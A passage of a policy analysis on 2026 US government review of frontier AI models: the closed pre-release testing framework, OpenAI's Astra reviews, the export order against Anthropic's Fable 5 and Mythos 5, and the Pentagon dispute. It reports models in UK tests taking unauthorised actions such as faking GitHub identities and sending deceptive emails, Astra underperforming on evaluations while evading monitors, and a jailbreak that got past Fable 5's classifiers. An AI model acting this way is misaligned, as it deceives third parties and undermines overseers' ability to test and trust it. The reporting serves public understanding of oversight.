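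During the review, according to Axios, the models stay in high-security environments, detailed logs record who uses them, and employees have limited access. It is unclear whose employees these are. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, suggests that the limit applies to the developer's staff. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which most release rules don't. Internal use matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased one. But the order requires protection against insider risk when the government has access to a model, so the limit may apply only to government employees, in which case it would not affect developers' internal use.

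Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Test results are more useful at that stage because testers examine nearly the same model and safeguards that the public will get. But this timing fits poorly with the order, which lets developers ask whether a model still under development is covered. A developer that waits until its model is nearly final learns the answer too late to change its plans easily.

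The framework also involves various officials in the review and puts no single office in charge. Several agencies may notice more than one would, but no one person can tell a developer that the review is over. This was already a difficulty with GPT-5.6, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

### Reviews since August

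GPT-6 Astra was the first prominent test of the finished framework. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model and would slow its development until it had adequate safeguards, as its own safety policy required. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The delay was therefore OpenAI's decision, although the government had a chance to examine the model before its release.

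Altman later confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and called the process productive. He said the review was voluntary, "But we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that officials had not asked for any changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) cautions against treating this as an approval, since the government had no approval to give.

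OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber functions blocked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes it as the company's first "Critical" model, able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The government wanted no changes to the model, which could mean that OpenAI's safeguards were already good or that the review was shallow. Outsiders cannot tell which, because no findings have been published.

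Later that month OpenAI dropped its plans to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), published by the conservative outlet RedState, presents the episode as an example of self-restraint. It attributes the decision to OpenAI's internal safety standard and mentions no government finding. Little information is available about any review of later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra because, as CBS News pointed out in September, neither the administration nor the developer has to disclose that a review took place.

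### Who does the testing

The NSA has two advantages as a reviewer: it knows about foreign attackers, and it does not depend on AI companies for money. But it also exploits software flaws for its own work, so early access to a model that finds them is useful to it apart from any review. Foreign developers have a particular reason to hesitate, because submitting a model to an American signals-intelligence agency could raise national-security concerns in their home countries, as Ropes & Gray notes.

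CAISI has worked more openly. By the time it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the administration's directives, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Within days the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that neither the department nor the White House had immediately explained the deletion.

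A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish, and his letter praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In August the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had abruptly removed two of CAISI's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls.

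The centre, now called CAISSI, still publishes general guidance. With the NSA and CISA, it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. Scale AI, a data and testing company, also published a 600-question chemistry benchmark that it had developed in partnership with the centre, along with scores for about 30 frontier models. But the public no longer gets the centre's own assessments of particular models, which it would need to check a developer's claims.

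The UK AI Security Institute has been more forthcoming. In its report on the July 2026 tests in which models attacked real targets, it counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. According to Nolan, the models created false GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate maintainers of real software projects. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents. It did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets, and it is building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner. Because the report embarrassed the institute as well as the developers, it is better evidence of the institute's independence than a formal guarantee would be.

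Like CAISI, the British institute still needs developers' agreement to test their models. A developer that can refuse a test can also set its terms, including which version the testers get, how long they have it, which safeguards are removed, and what they may publish. Testers who want access to the next model have a reason not to offend the developer. If they find a serious problem, they can ask the developer to fix it but cannot require it to. The companies that most need outside scrutiny can also decline to take part. Altman's "of course" is evidence about OpenAI, which had already told the government about its plans, but it is little evidence about a developer with something to hide.

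One benefit of consent is that willing developers send engineers and explain how a model works, as OpenAI did in Washington. An inspection that the developer opposes might reveal less. A government could keep that help and still have the power to compel access as a fallback, as the European Commission has had since August 2026 for models on the EU market.

Another problem, which no legal power would solve, is that a capability test measures only the abilities a model shows. OpenAI reported that when Astra was told to underperform in evaluations and evade detection, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI still judged Astra less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But the US category depends entirely on test results, so a model that hid its abilities could fall outside it. Reviewers also need other evidence, such as the developer's training records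 and what the model does in ordinary use.

### Whether the review is licensing in fact

A licensing system forbids an activity without permission, empowers an official to grant it, and punishes those who proceed without it. The order does none of these things. Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute to create such a system lawfully, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose permits without one.

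Critics reply that pressure can have the same effect as a law. Conner calls the system licensing in all but name because the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on 12 June and OpenAI accepted a limit on GPT-5.6 two weeks later. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the site of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called it a de facto licensing regime, and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The charge is hard to dismiss as partisan because a progressive think tank and groups that usually oppose regulation both make it.

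The release of GPT-5.6 supports them on permission. Officials approved the early customers, and OpenAI waited for the officials' agreement before releasing the model widely. The White House official's statement that no permission was required may be legally correct, but OpenAI did not act as if it were free to ignore the request.

The evidence about punishment is more mixed. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain why the cooperation began, though it may explain why OpenAI accepted much stricter conditions than it had expected. The government acted against Anthropic under export law, and officials gave security reasons. The action will look like a response to one dangerous product or a warning to the industry, depending on whether the reader finds those reasons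 convincing.

Astra's release looks much less like licensing, since OpenAI imposed the delay itself and the reviewers asked for nothing. But it does not refute the charge that review amounts to licensing, because outsiders would see the same thing if companies were doing in advance what they thought officials wanted. The clearest evidence against the charge would be a leading developer that declined a review, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences. No public example has settled the question. For now, the charge is well supported for June and July 2026 but unproven for the months since.

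Taking part could become obligatory even without threats. Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out to face informal pressure and damage to their reputations, because voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become standards of care. Big customers might also start asking whether a model has been through the federal review, which would make the voluntary process a condition of selling to them.

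### How much secrecy the tests need

There are sound reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, on purpose or by accident, and the scores would mean little. Max Fenkell of Scale AI made this point about the chemistry benchmark in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, arguing that governments need tests that models have never seen. Published cyber tests might also show foreign attackers which methods the NSA worries about most and which of its own systems it considers weak.

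These arguments for secrecy apply to the questions, scores and technical findings, but not to when the 30 days begin, who conducts the review or how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* points out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official who defended the decision to Axios said only that the government is not obliged to broadcast something because it is unclassified, which may be true but is not a security reason.

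Most of the critics accept some secrecy. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including R Street and Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

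De Mooy's comparison with export controls supports the administration's case for keeping the benchmark secret, but also its critics' case for publishing the threshold. An ability may be harder than an encryption key length to describe without giving something away, but OpenAI has published a plain-language definition of its "Critical" level in a sentence or two that contain nothing an attacker could use. The NSA could describe its threshold in equally general terms and keep the tasks that measure it classified.

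Secrecy most affects companies outside the framework. According to Nolan, smaller and open-source developers fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". However, companies outside the framework could also face fewer obstacles and catch up more quickly. Both effects are plausible, but small companies cannot currently read the rules, so they cannot know whether they are avoiding a burden or missing an opportunity.

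Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill for civilian oversight, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA's expertise is a good reason to involve it, though not necessarily to put its director in charge. CAISI's experience suggests that placing reviews in a civilian agency is not enough to keep them public. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, yet officials reportedly stopped its public reports. A civilian reviewer would need a legal right or duty to publish before the public could rely on it.

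### What a developer cannot demand

De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release and asks whether it does so under rules or at its own discretion. The table compares the order's provisions with the protections De Mooy proposes.

| Protection | Under Executive Order 14409 | De Mooy's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A developer may ask whether a model is covered; agencies share assessments "as appropriate" | Public categories of capability, so that a developer can predict a review before training ends |
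| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access, with no rule on extensions | A maximum period, then release by default |
| Reasons | No duty to give any | A written explanation based on published standards |
| Appeal | No procedure and no enforceable rights | Appeal to a different government authority |
| Public record | No duty to report reviews | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of restrictions |

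The missing deadline has the most immediate commercial effect. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the restricted preview began, and the public waited 13 days after that. Nobody outside the process knows whether those earlier meetings would count towards the 30 days under the new framework. The limit gives a developer little protection if it cannot tell when the period starts and therefore when it ends.

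Release by default would put the burden of acting on the government, which De Mooy thinks should have to name a legal power to hold a model back. An understaffed reviewer could run out of time and the developer could then release a dangerous model, which is a serious risk given the state of CAISSI. De Mooy's list of permitted outcomes partly addresses this risk. Besides approval, it includes approval with conditions, limited release and a fixed-length delay while reviewers gather more evidence. A reviewer could get two more weeks, for example, but would have to request them in writing.

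Written reasons would help even a developer that never appeals. If reviewers wrote that a particular jailbreak had defeated a model's cyber safeguards, the developer could fix it, and other companies could check their own models once the details were safe to share. Altman referred to "many changes" without explaining them, so other developers had no such details to check their models against.

In the meantime developers can bargain, complain in public or decline to take part. OpenAI bargained and complained publicly over GPT-5.6. The review issues no formal decision, so a developer could sue only over another government action, such as an export order. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in early September to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). On 13 October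 Conner wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that the framework was still unpublished, and that it was unclear which models it covered, who could read it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

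## Export controls on a released model: the Anthropic order of June 2026

The June executive order left the Commerce Department's power over exports intact. On 12 June 2026 Commerce used that power to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm HSF Kramer.

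### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strict classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like harmful hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the defensive programme Anthropic started in April.

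Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the White House about it. Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and at 5:21 pm Eastern Time the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before sending either model to any other country or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times.

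That evening the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Anthropic's older models stayed available. The company's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the following Monday, and talks continued daily.

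On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day.

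### What the two sides dispute

The government's case depends on how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

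Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to "read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws", and that the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

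These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not already get, but weaker evidence about the technique. A method that gets a model to find simple flaws in one program might also get it to find difficult ones in another, where Haiku would fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. But Amazon said it does not share the details of its discussions with governments, so outsiders have mostly had to choose between two interested parties' descriptions of the report.

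The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the first call included no technical details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

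Both accounts could be partly true. A company that asks for evidence before withdrawing its main product may think it is cooperating, while officials who believe they face an emergency may take the request as a refusal. The officials may also have been less patient because, according to several of Fox Business's sources, they had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June executive order. Only a record of the calls could settle what each side said.

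The jailbreak of Fable 5 by Amazon's researchers does not obviously explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to chosen partners. Semafor reported a possible separate reason, which was that US officials were concerned that some partners with access to Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too closely linked to China.

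Some critics suspected retaliation, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. On the other hand, the warning came from a major Anthropic investor with little to gain from a shutdown, and Commerce relaxed the order within two weeks. Hegseth's approval also does not establish why Commerce, a separate department, acted.

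Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI had reached that view by 12 June, Lutnick acted against the judgement of his own department's testers. If it tested the safeguards only afterwards, it is unclear which evaluation Kessler meant.

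### How a letter created a licence requirement

The United States controls exports of civilian products with military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually publishes a list of controlled items and the countries for which each needs a licence. Access to Anthropic's models was under no such control before 12 June, so Commerce needed a faster way to impose one.

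Commerce used an is-informed letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment period that normally precedes a new regulation. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and often follows them with public rules. Applying one to every foreign national was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

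Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end user", or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for finding such a risk. But the order also covered people who do not work for Chinese military intelligence, such as Canadian lawyers and Anthropic's French or Indian engineers.

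R Street points out that nothing in the order stopped an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner. A defender of the order could argue that a ban limited to China would do little because a Chinese agent would use an account in another country, but the same reasoning applies to a ban that exempts Americans.

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, fits a worldwide ban better because it isn't tied to particular countries. It lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. But section 4817 also contains a process for identifying such technologies that includes public notice and consultation between agencies. Lutnick's letter came without public notice, and it is an open question whether Commerce can lawfully set an interim control before that process.

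The deemed-export rule explains why the order applied inside the United States. When someone in the country releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the EAR treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a French engineer on a work visa copies controlled design files in Anthropic's San Francisco office, the law treats the company as having exported them to France. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so a colleague with a green card could read the same files freely. Rozenshtein notes that a control on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

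Anthropic had a possible exemption under section 734.7, which covers software that has already been widely disseminated. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, calls this argument plausible. But the argument is hard to reconcile with a stronger one, that none of the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 ever received a copy of it.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

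Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a piece of code. The model processes the request on Anthropic's servers, and a few paragraphs of text go back to Canada. This is an export only if something the regulations cover reached the programmer. The candidates are the model's weights, the text, and the use of the model.

Model weights are the closest match to the technology that export law usually covers. The Biden administration put them on the control list in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted open-weight models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said stifled innovation. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

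The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, though BIS was not enforcing it. Enforcing it would not have achieved what Lutnick wanted. The weights of Fable 5 never left Anthropic's servers, so the rule would have applied to foreign employees who handled them, but not to the programmer in Toronto. The rule might not have covered Fable 5 at all, since Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations.

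The EAR define technology as information necessary for the "development", "production" or "use" of an item they cover. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could meet this definition, such as instructions for building a controlled hacking tool. This theory avoids the main difficulty with weights, because the user plainly does receive the answer.

The theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Help with a contract or a holiday itinerary isn't technology in this sense, and neither is most help with ordinary programming. Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers would help develop. The government could defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. That argument would depend on how serious the jailbreak was,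 which is the fact the two sides dispute most.

Lutnick's letter seems to treat every use of the models by a foreign national as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security had taken a different view of cloud services for 17 years. Its 2009 advisory opinion concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The provider did not have to ask about the user's nationality. The opinion made an exception for providers that know their service will directly help with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities.

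BIS extended this reasoning in 2011, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. The agency decided that a cloud company did not export its customers' data by letting a foreign national maintain the servers that held it. Giving that person access to other controlled technology could still count as a deemed export.

The 2014 opinion comes closest to Anthropic's situation because it concerned people who used a finished program online without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even when foreign governments used restricted encryption programs on a server in the United States. It added that technology might still be exported in such a case (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014)). That remark leaves some room for the theory about outputs, but it is hard to reconcile with a ban on all access.

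These opinions are good evidence of how BIS understood the law, though they don't settle the question. Each addressed one company's facts, and none concerned a program that can write new technical information on request. In 2009 BIS also reasoned that the customer, rather than the cloud provider, gains the main benefit of exporting data produced on rented computers. That reasoning is weaker for an AI model, because the provider's own system writes the answer.

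The Harvard Law Review essay notes that when BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The essay also notes that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. People who use Fable 5 don't see its weights or design.

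Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a foreign rival trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. On this argument, access can amount to transferring the technology if enough answers let a rival reproduce much of the model's ability. The essay responds that object code isn't a controlled release just because it could be reverse engineered, and that the same should hold for access to a model that could be distilled. Even if one rejects that comparison, distillation takes a great many questions, so it is a reason to restrict accounts that behave like a rival laboratory but not to ban a Canadian programmer who asks a single question.

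Congress has considered filling this gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary determined that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This would cover the programmer in Toronto if the model counted as an item subject to export law. In late November the bill had still passed only the House (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

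Mayer Brown infers that Commerce lacked the power in June, since Congress would not need to grant a power the department already had. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is indirect evidence of what a 2018 law means.

BIS has since moved away from its old position, at least for chips. In November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Exporters now need a licence to supply such chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS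 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS can also impose this requirement by notifying a particular company, much as it did with Anthropic.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule a significant exception to the 2009 guidance. BIS had pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The rule covers chips and servers, so it doesn't decide whether using a model is an export. It is much more precise than the June letter. It names the countries, sets a figure for computing power and invites public comments.

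### Review by other agencies, Congress and the courts

The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications alongside Commerce. At a House hearing in July, Kessler confirmed that they had not reviewed the Anthropic order before it was issued. He said that BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters and was not obliged to. Skipping the review is reasonable when BIS is stopping one suspicious shipment of chips. It is harder to defend for an order that foreseeably shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users, because other departments might have known whether their own staff or contractors depended on it.

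Members of Congress had objected within a week of the order. On 18 June two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding and the tests behind it, whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had followed the process in section 4817. Several questions concerned how the controls could be lifted, including what Anthropic had to do and who would decide. When an order has no published criteria, a company has to learn these things by negotiation.

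Anthropic chose to negotiate. It could have applied for a licence instead, but Lutnick's letter gave no standard for granting one. A lawsuit would have been slow and uncertain, in part because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so the company would mainly have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public a few weeks earlier, which gave it another reason to want a quick settlement.

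One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The legal-technology company, which has employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

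Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after the government lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The case ended without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

### What changed before Commerce lifted the order

Anthropic's only technical change was to train a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Fable 5 otherwise came back with the same abilities. Anthropic maintains that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the general problem that had alarmed officials remained.

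Anthropic's promises to the government probably mattered more. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments: Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic went further in its own announcement, offering government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and a significant allocation of computing power for government testing and research.

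Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Pre-release testing under the June executive order is voluntary for every developer, but Anthropic now risks a new export order if Commerce decides the company isn't cooperating. Spencer Fane points out that the exact terms are secret and that the letter provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion and so was not neutral, but its criticism follows from the text of the letter.

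Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, because the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious one is. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different attacks it makes possible;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could find out about it.

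On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the others, since it seems to have required little more than an ordinary request, and Anthropic described it publicly on the day of the order. A shared scale would have given officials and the company a specific question to test together, ideally before the government ordered a shutdown, though it would not have ended the argument about how much the technique added to existing tools.

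### An 18-day order as a precedent

The order has little weight as legal precedent, since no judge reviewed it and BIS published no rule applying its reasoning to other developers. It matters more in practice because it showed that Commerce could take a leading model off the market within hours by writing to one company.

Officials have made clear that they could issue such an order again. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. Because Kessler is in charge of export controls, his linking them to the voluntary review is strong evidence for critics who call the review coercive. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat,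 complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all.

The case for keeping the power is that dangerous abilities can come to light after a release, when it is too late for pre-release testing. Rulemaking takes months, and an attacker might need only days. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the handling of the Anthropic episode by saying that officials had addressed the security concerns "in just two weeks". Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants Congress to create that power through a transparent process based on technical facts. It says the June order fell short of this.

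The worldwide shutdown happened partly because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship. If developers can cut off only foreign users, a future order would cause less disruption in the United States. It would also be easier for officials to issue, because fewer American customers would complain.

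Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach within existing law. BIS has a holding category on its control list, numbered 0Y521, for items that it has not yet classified in detail. It could publish a control there listing the technical abilities that bring a model under the rules, so that developers would know before a release whether they needed a licence. This would not settle whether a foreign user who sends a prompt has received an export. The government would need a favourable court ruling or a new law, such as the Remote Access Security Act, to settle that.

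## Government purchasing: the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic

A government can also influence developers as a customer. It can write conditions into its contracts, stop buying from a company that rejects them, or make its other contractors stop using that company's products. The last step hurts a developer most because it loses business from private companies too. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried all three against Anthropic.

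The Pentagon designated Anthropic, rather than a particular model, a supply-chain risk. The resulting exclusion applied to every Claude model, regardless of its abilities or test results.

### The dispute over two military uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work with a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick and strike a target without a person deciding. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that, with both bans in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200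 million.

That autumn the Pentagon said it would not put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, unless Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

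Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 pm on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

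Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as payroll.

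### The two statutes and the two rulings

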